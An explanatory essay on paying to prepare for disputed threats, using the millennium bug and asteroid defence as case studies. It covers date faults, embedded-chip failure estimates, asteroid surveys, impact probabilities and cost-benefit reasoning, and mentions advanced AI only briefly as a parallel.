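# Paying to prepare for disputed threats: the millennium bug, asteroid defence and advanced AI

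## The millennium bug and dangerous asteroids, and why people doubted them

The year 2000 problem (Y2K), which newspapers called the millennium bug, was a fault in computers that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s, companies and governments in many countries paid to find the affected systems, repair or replace them, and test the results before the date arrived. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, with a likely range of $50 billion to $150 billion.

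Planetary defence means finding and tracking asteroids and comets that come near Earth, and preparing to deflect one or to limit the harm from an impact. It has always been a far smaller undertaking than preparing for the millennium bug. NASA, the US space agency, spent a few million dollars a year on it at first and a few hundred million later. Even the later amount is roughly a hundredth of what Americans spent on the millennium bug in each of the peak years, 1998 and 1999.

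The millennium bug and dangerous asteroids are both contested threats, dangers whose probability, size or existence informed people dispute when somebody has to commit money. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and no asteroid has destroyed a city in modern times, so nobody can point to a disaster that the spending visibly prevented. People now cite both cases in arguments about advanced AI (systems at or beyond the current frontier), because experts disagree about whether such systems could cause a catastrophe and governments must decide what to spend before the question is settled. Those who want more spending cite the two cases as proof that societies can prepare for something that has never happened, while doubters cite the millennium bug as proof that societies can waste a fortune doing so.

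### The two-digit date

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory cost so much that programmers shortened records wherever they could, including by writing 1968 as 68. Much business data was also stored on punched cards with only eighty columns. Few people expected the programs to still be in use in 2000. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, who had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and, as head of the US central bank, told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved. Memory later became cheap, but programmers kept using two-digit years because new software had to exchange dates with old software.

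The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, gave a simple example of the fault. From 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005 is exactly seven years. A computer that holds only the last two digits of each year has to work with 98 and 05:

05 − 98 = −93

A program that drops the minus sign returns 93 years. According to the committee, other programs would return −7. This is probably because their arithmetic wraps round at 100, which makes 93 and −7 the same number. A bank that charged mortgage interest on either figure would send out a nonsensical bill, and the wrong number might pass through several other programs before anyone noticed it.

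Programs that compared or sorted dates went wrong in the same way. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, and the records gave her birth year as "88". Thomas lists several related faults that repair teams had to look for. Some personal computers had clocks that could not roll over from 1999 and would jump back to 1980 or 1994. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file. Others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

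The most obviously exposed systems were the large, old ones that handled payrolls, pensions, bank accounts and insurance. The risk to embedded systems, chips with fixed software inside equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices, was much less certain. Many of these chips subtract one clock reading from another, for instance to measure the flow through a pump or the gap between two trains. Brown and Campbell explained that this made them hard to check, because a fault could depend on whether the device was running at midnight on 31 December 1999. If it was, it might register an enormous interval, or time running backwards. If it was switched off at midnight and on again in the morning, it would take both readings in the same century and might work perfectly. Nobody knew how many such chips there were. When the carmaker Chrysler tested one of its plants by turning the clocks forward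 to 31 December 1999, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out.

### Near-Earth objects and what an impact does

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's, which astronomers define as coming within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Most of the material that reaches Earth is tiny and burns up. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the effects of larger pieces in *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019).

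| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Objects of this size or larger | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 80–180 years | 2.6–5.5 million | 2 | Fireball and shockwave, minor damage |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | about 24,000 | about 500 | Destruction across a region or country |
| 1 km | 520,000 years | about 900 | 80,000 | Global effects, many millions dead |
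| 10 km | 120 million years | 4 | 80 million | Human extinction |

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded high above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, with 20 to 30 times the energy of the first atomic bombs. Broken glass injured more than 1,600 people, and property damage was about $30 million. Nobody has experience of an impact by a 140-metre asteroid. If an asteroid a kilometre across struck, dust and other debris would be a greater danger than the blast, because they could change the climate enough to ruin harvests around the world for several years.

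These intervals are averages, so they can't be used to predict when the next impact will happen. An average gap of 20,000 years means a chance of about one in 200 in any century, and for a one-kilometre object the chance is about one in 5,000. Estimates differ a little. In Popular Science's *How often do asteroids come near Earth?*, the planetary scientist Richard Binzel put the gap for 140-metre objects at about 25,000 years.

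Astronomers can change these odds by searching, because once they have found an object and calculated its orbit, they know whether it will hit. Survey completeness is the estimated share of all near-Earth objects above a given size that they have found. NASA (2023) put it at about 95 percent for objects over a kilometre, with none of those found a current threat. For objects of 140 metres and more, the NASA Office of Inspector General, in *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), gave a figure of about 45 percent, which leaves some 13,000 still to find. The total must also be estimated, which NASA does by counting the asteroids in part of the sky and working out the whole population from that.

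### The two cases in time

Y2K had a deadline and asteroid defence has none, which is why one column below stops and the other runs on.

| Year | Millennium bug | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | | Luis Alvarez and colleagues argue that an impact killed off the dinosaurs |
| 1984 | Jerome and Marilyn Murray publish an early book on the fault, *Computers in Crisis* | |
| 1989 | | A sub-kilometre asteroid, 1989 FC, narrowly misses Earth |
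| 1992 | | A NASA report proposes finding 90 percent of objects over 1 km |
| 1993 | Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" alarms the computer trade | |
| 1994 | | Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hits Jupiter |
| 1998 | President Clinton sets up a council to coordinate Y2K work | NASA adopts the 90 percent goal |
| 2000 | The date changes and few systems fail | |
| 2005 | | Congress tells NASA to find 90 percent of objects over 140 m within 15 years |
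| 2010 | | NASA reaches its goal for objects over 1 km |
| 2013 | | Chelyabinsk explosion |
| 2016 | | NASA opens a Planetary Defense Coordination Office |
| 2020 | | NASA misses the 140 m deadline |
| 2022 | | NASA's DART spacecraft hits an asteroid and changes its orbit |
| 2026 | | Original launch year of NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding asteroids, which NASA has put back to 2028 |

### What the doubters said

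Sceptics of Y2K, several of whom knew computers well, said it was an ordinary bug that consultants and newspapers had exaggerated into a catastrophe. In AVweb's *Why the Millennium Bug Won't Bite*, a programmer with thirty years' experience pointed out that financial systems had handled dates after 2000 since the 1970s, because they had to process thirty-year bonds. Credit card companies had met the problem when they issued the first cards that would expire in 2000. The programmer concluded that the faults would appear a few at a time over many years, and that the greater risk was that frightened investors would cause the crash they feared.

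The security engineer Ross Anderson examined systems at the University of Cambridge, whose more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges he considered a fair sample of small and medium-sized organisations. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, complained of much noise and "little hard data", since organisations that had spent fortunes refused to share what they found. None of the bugs found at Cambridge by then would have done serious harm if the university had ignored them until January 2000. In a University of Cambridge statement, also titled *The Millennium Bug*, he added that the average small business owner who was doing nothing at all appeared to be acting "quite rationally".

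The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had also written against the spending beforehand, made the fullest case against it in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). He argued that a plausible claim about old mainframe computers had spread without evidence to lifts, vending machines and electronic devices of every kind. He reasoned that any chip that depended critically on the right date would already fail whenever someone changed its battery. He also argued that every leap year must have produced a number of date errors, and that they could not have been serious because nobody had heard of them.

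That last argument is weaker than it looks. Thomas reproduces an account of an aluminium plant whose control program worked out the date by subtracting the days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the answer was zero, which the program could not accept. The whole system shut down, damaging equipment and holding up production. But the account also helps Quiggin's case, because a sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software and its operators, warned in time, overrode it by hand.

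Consultants certainly profited from the millennium bug. Thomas, who led Y2K services at the large firm Deloitte & Touche, admitted that suppliers forced needless upgrades on customers, and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. His admission is somewhat more credible because he has an interest in defending the work. When the date passed quietly, the NZ Herald found websites full of people who felt cheated, and consultants were their most common target. Quiggin thought the consultants had amplified a fear that was already well established, and he did not put the main blame on them.

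People more often dismissed the asteroid threat than argued against it. Few who looked into the matter denied that impacts happen, but doubters said the odds were too small to concern a government. The chance of an impact by an object of 140 metres or more is indeed small, about one in 5,000 over a four-year term of office. The threat also sounded like a film plot. Hollywood released *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* in 1998, the year NASA took up its search goal, and astronomers spoke ruefully of a "giggle factor" when they raised the subject with officials. That ridicule has largely faded. The Inspector General cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which six in ten Americans made watching for dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA.

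### Existence, size and waiting

People who argued about these dangers were often arguing about different questions, which call for different evidence. One person may doubt that the threat exists, another may think it real but small, and a third may accept its size but think it cheaper to deal with the harm when it comes than to prepare in advance.

People disagreed less about whether these threats existed than the tone of the debate suggests. Anyone could reproduce the date fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and Anderson himself said that the bug was not harmless. The evidence that asteroids were dangerous took longer to gather, but little was left to dispute once geologists had linked a crater in Mexico to the death of the dinosaurs and people had watched a comet hit Jupiter.

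The size of each danger was disputed. For Y2K, it depended on whether failures would come one by one, as nuisances, or all at once, each making the others harder to repair. For asteroids, it depended partly on the waves that ocean impacts would cause. Early studies suggested that even a small object falling in the ocean would raise a wave capable of wrecking coastal cities. Later work found that such waves would mostly break near the point of impact or on the continental shelf, which lowered the estimated danger from small asteroids.

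Analysts who try to put numbers on such questions usually calculate an expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, if an asteroid impact had a yearly chance of one in 500,000 and would kill 50 million people, the expected loss would be 100 deaths a year. An official can then convert that into money using the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. This makes it possible to compare rare disasters with road accidents. The result is only as reliable as the probability used, and for Y2K there was no earlier date change from which to estimate one.

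There was a reasonable case for repairing systems only if they broke, a policy the trade called fix on failure. Most Y2K faults were cheap to mend once found. The main expense was searching and testing, so a firm that waited for faults to appear could save most of the cost. Brown and Campbell cite a survey in which about a tenth of businesses were doing this with their embedded chips. They also note that the policy is limited because some failures are catastrophic and irreversible.

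An asteroid impact is clearly a failure of that sort. But governments can wait to build a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid, provided they search in the meantime, because the path of a known object can be predicted many years ahead. Astronomers get no such warning of objects they have missed. In July 2019 they discovered 2019 OK, an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres wide, on the day it flew past Earth inside the Moon's orbit.

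### Harm to others, and the trouble with success

Waiting may also suit the person who waits but hurt others. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Brown and Campbell's example was Air Vietnam, a small airline which, according to press reports, planned to ground its old aircraft on 31 December and 1 January rather than pay to have them checked. That may have been sensible for the airline, but the hotels and taxi drivers who depended on its passengers had no say. A power company or bank that took the same gamble could do far more damage to others, which is the standard argument for government intervention.

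A government can arrange for preparations in several ways, which differ in who pays. An unfunded mandate is a legal duty imposed without the money to carry it out, so whoever must obey it pays. An emergency supplemental is money that the US Congress votes for an urgent need outside the normal yearly budget, so the taxpayer pays.

Successful preparation prevents the harm, which makes the preparation look unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox. In *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, the journalist Francine Uenuma (2019) describes how relief in the first days of January 2000 turned into derision, and how both those who had predicted disaster and those who had laughed at them could claim that events had proved them right. John Koskinen, who ran President Clinton's Y2K council, boarded a flight to New York on the night of the date change to show the public that flying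 was safe. "If nobody had done anything," he told her, "I wouldn't have taken the flight."

His remark is sincere, but it doesn't settle the question, because the night would probably also have been quiet if the danger had been slight from the start. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to look at places that had the same computers but did much less to prepare them.

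## Measuring the danger before it arrived

Managers and officials had to set Y2K budgets in 1997 or 1998, before they could see which countries came through well, but they could learn a good deal about their own machines by turning the clocks forward. Astronomers have no such test for asteroids, so they estimate how many exist and calculate whether each known one will hit Earth.

### Lists, repairs and clocks set forward

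Most large organisations tackled Y2K by listing every system they owned, working out which important ones used dates, repairing or replacing those, testing them and then putting them back into service. Thomas describes how hard it was just to make the list. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. At one of Britain's hundred largest listed companies, he met sixty departmental computing directors and found that none was confident of rebuilding the key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had kept their own undocumented versions of the software and then left.

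Asking suppliers about their equipment was cheaper than inspecting it, but less reliable. *Utilities and the National Power Grid* (1998), the record of a June hearing of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes testimony from James Rubright of the gas pipeline company Sonat. He explained that his firm had begun by requesting certificates from its suppliers, but soon decided that these were not enough and began assessing every important device itself.

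Programmers could fix a faulty date thoroughly by widening the year to four digits, but they then had to change the programs, the stored data and every other system that exchanged data with them. A cheaper fix, called windowing, kept the two digits and changed how the program read them. For example, 00 to 19 could mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 could mean 1920 to 1999, so the program correctly counted seven years from 98 to 05. Windowing caused errors if connected systems used different cut-off years, and it only postponed the fault, in this example until 2020. Many firms bought a new system instead.

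The next step was testing. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a guide that the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem summarised. Once the test equipment was ready, staff were to test each program alone, then several together, then the complete system, and finally the whole chain of systems through which the data passed.

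Testers found some alarming faults. When engineers set the systems of London's Millennium Dome to five minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and waited, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. A Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. BP Exploration told its consultants that finding a single error on its oil platforms had justified the entire programme.

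Thomas collected all four examples, and the evidence behind them is uneven. *The Times* reported that the ministry had admitted the Rapier fault. The reactor story comes from a website that gathered Y2K reports, and the BP story comes from Thomas's own consultants, who found the error and whose business was finding such errors. The general point does not depend on any one example, since thousands of organisations ran the same kind of test on payroll and accounting software and found faults they had to fix. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its systems would have stopped.

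The food company Kraft made a rarer kind of measurement, testing all 832 programmable controllers that ran its factory machinery. About 10 percent used dates in some way, and 4 percent of those had a fault. That was three controllers, or about 0.4 percent of the total. Kraft still treated every controller as critical, because a fault in one could leave a production line undercooking food, forcing the company to stop the line and destroy the product.

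### Failures that came early

Some programs had to handle dates in 2000 well before the year arrived, and several of them failed publicly. About a tenth of Visa's card terminals could not accept a card that expired after 1999. Visa asked its banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, and later threatened to fine banks whose terminals still failed. An insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In December 1999, British shops found that card machines made by Racal were rejecting valid cards because the machines looked four working days ahead. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

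Analysts used these early failures to forecast later ones. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem quoted a survey of 128 large American companies by Cap Gemini, a consultancy that also sold Y2K repairs. In the survey, 7 percent of companies had met a Y2K problem by December 1997, and 37 percent by March 1998. This rise may overstate how fast failures were spreading, because the survey counted any problem, however small, and companies that had just begun looking for date errors were bound to notice more of them.

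The research firm Gartner made a more testable forecast. It expected a quarter of all Y2K errors to happen during 1999, mostly in the second half, according to Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999). Many organisations began their financial year in July and ran forecasts six months ahead, so their software would have to handle dates in 2000 by then. The federal government and a third of American companies would start theirs in October. These dates served as early tests, and they passed without serious disruption. That was fairly good news about accounting software, although it could not show whether the repairs had worked or the faults had been mild.

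It also gave little information about embedded systems. Andy Kyte, a research director at Gartner, warned that most of their faults would not show until 2000. People therefore had the fewest early failures to learn from in the part of the problem they feared most.

### The embedded-chip figure

Estimates of how many embedded systems would fail started high. Thomas cites a February 1998 leaflet in which Action 2000, the British government's awareness campaign, estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems and stated that around 5 percent had failed tests. Action 2000 put the rate at typically 15 percent in factories and between 50 and 80 percent among the more sophisticated devices. At the Senate hearing in June 1998, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, estimated that 2 to 5 percent of chips would fail.

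In late 1998 and early 1999, the usual projection was that 2 to 3 percent of embedded devices would fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 predicted a rate of 0.001 percent. Gartner thought 50 billion embedded devices were in use, so a 2 percent rate would have meant a billion failures, and a 0.001 percent rate half a million.

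The committee gave no source for either figure, so the origin of the first is partly guesswork. The best clue is a forecast Kyte gave to a Gartner symposium before the date change, which Tech Monitor reported. He divided embedded systems by type, and the rates differed enormously between types.

| Type of device | Where found | Share Kyte expected to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple microcontroller, rarely with a clock | Washing machines, door chimes, refrigerators | 1 in 100,000 |
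| Microprocessor that reaches a clock over a network | Various equipment | Under 0.25 percent |
| Microprocessor with a clock on the same board | Various equipment | 7 percent briefly, 2 percent persistently |
| Large system containing many chips | Telephone systems, petrochemical plants, factory control | At least 35 percent |

One in 100,000 is 0.001 percent, the figure that the Senate committee later reported for embedded chips in general. Kyte's 2 percent rate for persistent trouble in processors with their own clocks is close to the earlier projection. People probably took a rate that was about right for boards with clocks and applied it to every chip in the world, when simple microcontrollers made up more than 80 percent of the total. The testing probably made the mistake easier, because engineers began with the equipment that worried them. At the hearing, Bennett gave the example of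 an oil refinery with 90 systems that used a microprocessor. The company had documents for 70 of them, found that 12 depended on dates, and saw 4 fail. The failure rate was a third among the systems that depended on dates, but about 6 percent among those with documents.

People also used the word "failure" for very different things. IndustryWeek's *Electric Utility Industry Ready For 2000, Says Y2K Report* describes test results that the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the power industry's reliability body, gave the government in spring 1999. Fewer than 3 percent of the components tested had needed a repair, and most of those repairs were cosmetic. So 2 to 3 percent may have been a roughly correct estimate of the devices with some date fault, but far too high for those that would stop working. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and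 the World Bank had helped to set up, observed that a "failure" in an embedded device often meant wrong management information with no loss of service, and thought too few people had asked "So what?"

Chip specialists had doubted the estimate from early on, and no single person corrected it. In *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled*, Turley (1997) explained that most embedded systems ignored the year because they had no use for it. A lift controller may need to know whether it is a weekday, so the worst result would probably be a lift that followed its weekday routine on a Saturday. He expected maintenance to be the main problem, because many chips had their programs permanently built in and engineers would have to replace the whole board.

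Test results began to support him in 1998. Charles Siebenthal of the Electric Power Research Institute told Bennett's hearing that component tests had found mainly nuisances, such as wrong dates on screens and computers that needed restarting. He called these findings encouraging but very preliminary, because tests of larger systems had produced conflicting results. At the same hearing, Bennett put the chance that the power grid would fail at 40 percent. He explained that he had come up with the number when reporters pressed him for one, and that he was ready to change it as better information came in. He later changed his mind, and by February 1999 his committee thought a prolonged nationwide blackout unlikely. ESJ's *NERC Report Says Power Grid Safe from Y2K* (1999) had already reported that tests indicated wrong dates in logs and displays but no major problems that would cause blackouts.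 In April 1999, however, GAO judged that embedded systems still put the nation's electric power at risk.

Hospitals had a similar experience. The NZ Herald interviewed Michael De Coursey, who was responsible for 14,000 pieces of medical equipment in Auckland. Eighteen months earlier, there was real concern that heart defibrillators would fail. His engineers checked each type of equipment and found nothing that threatened a patient. Most of the faulty items only needed their dates reset.

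This reassuring evidence took a long time to change the official figure, mainly because nobody could tell a bad chip from a good one without testing it. A circuit board might carry 20 to 50 chips from various manufacturers, and a supplier might use different chips in two devices with the same name, model number and year. Companies were also slow to share results, because they feared that anything they disclosed would help someone sue them. Koskinen met chip manufacturers, the firms that assembled their products, power companies and telephone companies, and found that none of them knew the extent of the problem.

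Equipment also took time to replace. Louis Marcoccia, a consultant to utilities, told the 1998 hearing that a major piece of industrial equipment needed 12 to 18 months. A company that waited for a firm failure rate in the autumn of 1999 would have had no time left to act if the rate had been bad. Most companies had aimed to finish by December 1998, and the power industry had done more than three-quarters of its testing and repairs by the end of March 1999. The estimate of 0.001 percent rested on tests like those the money had paid for, so it could hardly have come first. (Whether so low a rate means that the money was wasted is a separate question.)

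### Counting asteroids that nobody has found

Astronomers face an odder measurement problem, because to judge how complete a survey is, they need to know the size of a population they have mostly not seen. They estimate it much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later casts the net again. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have been about half of all the fish.

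For asteroids, the catalogued objects correspond to the marked fish. Suppose a telescope searches part of the sky, without using the catalogue to decide where to look, and picks up 100 objects larger than 140 metres. If 45 of them are already in the catalogue, survey completeness is about 45 percent. If the catalogue holds about 11,000 such objects, the total is 11,000 divided by 0.45, or roughly 24,000.

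This simple version underestimates how many asteroids remain undiscovered, because some are easier to find than others. A large, pale asteroid that often comes near Earth will probably turn up in both searches, while a dark one that spends most of its time on the sunward side of Earth may be missed by both. Astronomers correct for this by simulating a large population of asteroids and calculating which ones the telescope would have seen, given where it pointed each night and how faint an object it could detect. If it would have seen only one in five simulated asteroids of a certain size and orbit, they count each real one it found as five.

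Size is another source of error, because an ordinary telescope measures reflected sunlight, and a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. Infrared telescopes measure the heat an asteroid gives off, which is a better guide to its size. In 2011 scientists working on NASA's infrared survey, NEOWISE, estimated that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, of which astronomers had already found 911. They also cut the estimate for asteroids between 100 metres and a kilometre wide from about 35,000 to about 19,500, though later estimates for this range went up again. The count of the largest asteroids has been much steadier, because few are left to find.

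### How a probability rises and then collapses

Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they want to know whether it will hit Earth. A few nights of observation fix its orbit only roughly, and the error grows as they project the orbit forward. Suppose they predict that the asteroid will cross Earth's path some years from now, somewhere on a line 1.3 million kilometres long. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on that line and every point is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1 percent.

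More observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance of impact is now above 3 percent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Further observations shorten the line again, this time probably leaving Earth off it, and the chance then drops to almost nothing. (Real calculations give more weight to the middle of the line than to its ends and allow for Earth's gravity, but the probability behaves in the same way.) It is therefore quite normal for the probability to climb for weeks when an asteroid is going to miss. If the calculations are sound, about 32 of every 33 objects that reach 3 percent will miss.

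A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. By late January 2025 the estimated chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had risen above 1 percent, and on 18 February NASA put it at 3.1 percent, the highest ever calculated for an object of that size or larger. New observations lowered the estimate to 1.5 percent the next day. By 24 February it was 0.004 percent, and astronomers had in effect ruled out an impact in 2032.

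The asteroid's size was uncertain throughout the scare. Its brightness was consistent with a width of 40 to 90 metres, and because impact energy grows with the cube of the width, an asteroid at the upper end would have about eleven times as much energy as one at the lower end. Later heat measurements from the James Webb Space Telescope gave a width of about 60 metres. That is roughly the size of the object that flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908, so the asteroid could have destroyed a city.

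The timing was lucky, because the asteroid was moving away and after the spring of 2025 it would have been very hard to observe until it came back in 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3 percent when it faded, governments would have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft without much better information or wait three years for it, leaving only about four years before the possible impact.

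### The Torino scale and the cost of false alarms

Astronomers learned to be careful with such numbers after an embarrassment in 1998. On 11 March that year an astronomical bureau announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to Earth in October 2028 and that a collision could not be ruled out. The announcement made news around the world. The next day other astronomers found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which showed that it would miss by about 950,000 kilometres. Others worked out that the original observations, properly analysed, had already ruled out an impact.

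Richard Binzel had been working on a simple public scale for announcing possible asteroid impacts, and astronomers adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with its energy. Level 0 means the chance is effectively nil or the object is too small to matter. Level 1 covers routine discoveries, levels 2 to 4 merit astronomers' attention, and levels 5 to 7 are threatening. Levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions, with 10 reserved for a global catastrophe. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that would cause local destruction. Only Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, has been rated higher. It reached level 4 in December 2004, with a 2.7 percent chance of impact in April 2029, until astronomers found it on older images and ruled that date out.

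A single number is easy to report but leaves out information that decision-makers need. The Torino scale takes little account of how much time is left before a possible impact, and a rating of 3 doesn't show that most objects at that level will fall back to 0. In 2005 astronomers rewrote the scale's descriptions, partly because the old wording for level 1 had made routine discoveries sound alarming.

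False alarms can waste money if people act on them too soon, and can make people stop trusting later warnings. For asteroids both harms have been small, mainly because officials respond in steps. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1 percent, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued a formal notice. A second group, which plans space missions against asteroids, met and decided to wait for more observations. The scare took up telescope time and some meetings, but led to no evacuations or rocket orders.

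False alarms about Y2K cost far more, because they lasted longer and set off work that people had to pay for. The fear that lifts would fail is a good example. Heathrow told Thomas that it would have to close the airport if its lifts failed, and Christopher Dodd, vice chairman of Bennett's committee, named a lift as one of three places he would not want to be at midnight. Koskinen recalled in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview published by the US government's Office of International Information Programs, that about a year of testing had shown that lifts did not have a problem.

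### What could be learned cheaply

An asteroid's orbit has to be worked out only once for every country to benefit, as happened with 2024 YR4, and astronomers routinely publish their observations. Each Y2K test was cheap too, but it mainly helped whoever ran it, and there were billions of devices. By June 1998 the power industry's shared database held about 300 sets of test results, and members had contributed even those only after long negotiations by the industry's lawyers.

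Testing every device in a random sample of embedded devices and publishing the results would probably have exposed the error in the early failure rate by 1998. Astronomers correct for what their telescopes miss, whereas Bennett's range of 2 to 5 percent came with no account of which chips people had tested or why. Kraft's count shows that a full inventory could produce a usable rate. Operators of critical plant would still have had to search for faulty chips, because even a perfect sample would not have shown which ones they were, just as knowing that there are 24,000 large asteroids does not show which of them will hit.

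Organisations preparing for the millennium bug could have searched for faults in fewer places. In mid-1999 the American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure listing the few systems at risk in a chemical plant. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported a similar saving in software repair. In 1996 experts had put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998, but better tools cut it to a few pennies. Organisations that started late benefited at little cost because those that started early had already paid to test lifts and develop the tools.

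## The cost-benefit case for spending

Once a manager has estimated how likely a system is to fail, deciding whether to repair it in advance takes only a simple calculation. Economists and scientists have applied much the same calculation to asteroids and advanced AI, but there the results depend far more on their assumptions.

### Repairing now or waiting

Suppose it would cost a firm C to find and repair the date faults in a system. If the firm waits, there is a chance p that the system will fail. The firm would then suffer a loss L, such as unsent invoices or a stopped production line, and would also pay R for a late repair. Waiting costs p(L + R) on average, so the firm should repair in advance if

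C < p(L + R)

The common estimate of C for software was about $1 per line of code. Brown and Campbell report that the American railway Union Pacific had 12 million lines in 7,000 programs and expected to need 200,000 hours to convert them, or 100 people working for a year. That is a minute per line, so $1 a line would pay for staff at $60 an hour, and the whole job would cost $12 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure would cost the railway $100 million in lost business and $20 million in emergency repairs. Repairing in advance would then save money on average if p was above 10 percent. For old accounting and payroll software, p was probably well above that. Los Angeles County expected about 60 percent of its systems to stop. At that rate, waiting would cost the railway $72 million on average, six times the price of the repair.

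Repairing a system after it fails (R) often costs less than fixing it in advance (C), because the firm doesn't have to search for faults. Many firms therefore left their less important systems until the new year. But R could rise sharply if systems failed at thousands of firms in the same week and the firms competed for the same programmers and spare parts. By late 1999, some devices already had long waiting lists.

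Repairs can also go wrong. Some experts told Brown and Campbell's department that 5 to 10 percent of software still had some defect after programmers had fixed and extensively checked it. If a repaired system still has a chance q of failing, the repair is worth only (p − q)(L + R). The remaining risk hardly matters when p is 60 percent, but it can remove most of the benefit when p is near 10 percent.

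The answer is most sensitive to p, because nobody knew it well. The projected failure rate for embedded chips fell by a factor of at least 2,000 in about a year. If a device costs $500 to test, then at the earlier rate of 2 percent, testing pays if a failure would cost more than $25,000, which is true of a lot of factory equipment. At the later rate of 0.001 percent, it pays only if a failure would cost more than $50 million, which is true of an oil platform and very little else. If Union Pacific's p had fallen by the same factor, the average cost of waiting would have dropped from $72 million to $36,000, and the railway should have refused to pay more than a third of a cent per line. Nobody found a comparable overestimate of the risk to old business software.

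Some tests can be worthwhile even when p is very low, because L can be enormous. Quiggin thought most of the money was wasted and preferred a policy of fix on failure, but he exempted a few critical systems. He disagreed with the repair programmes largely about how many systems should be exempt.

Quiggin also argued that managers should have lowered their estimate of p during 1999. He used Gartner's forecast that 35 percent of failures would come that year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system during 1999, he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. That conclusion is too confident. If two such failures had been expected in 1999, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of seeing none, and about four would have been expected in 2000. Embedded systems were also expected to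 fail later than accounting software. His argument is much stronger as a reason for firms to stop spending on their less important systems in the autumn of 1999.

The formula counts a 1 percent risk of losing $100 million as equal to a certain cost of $1 million. A firm that the loss would bankrupt should pay more than $1 million to avoid the risk, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average. Brown and Campbell compared much of the Y2K spending to insurance, and expected cautious firms to spend more than bold ones facing the same risk.

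### Averaging asteroid deaths over centuries

In 2002 NASA asked a team of scientists whether it should start searching for asteroids less than a kilometre wide. The team's report, *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), estimated how many people asteroids kill in an average year, put a money value on those lives, and compared the total with the price of telescopes.

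The team estimated deaths separately for each size of asteroid. One about 157 metres wide would destroy everything within 40 kilometres. That circle covers about one part in 100,000 of the Earth's surface, so in a world of 6 billion people it would contain 58,000 on average. An asteroid of roughly that size hits Earth on average once every 14,000 years, which makes about four deaths a year. The toll would vary enormously between impacts, and three-quarters of them would kill nobody because they would happen over oceans or empty land.

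The team added the harm from waves caused by ocean impacts and from the worldwide crop failures that a very large asteroid would cause. It estimated that the danger remaining after the existing search for the largest objects ended in 2008 would be about 300 casualties a year, with a range from 81 to 1,105. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing how large an asteroid has to be to disrupt the climate. Varying that threshold alone gave estimates of 3 to 695 deaths a year from worldwide effects.

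More than half of the 300 were people whose homes would flood. The team expected most of them to escape and counted them as a stand-in for property damage. It suggested that perhaps a tenth would die, which would bring the number of deaths to about 155 a year.

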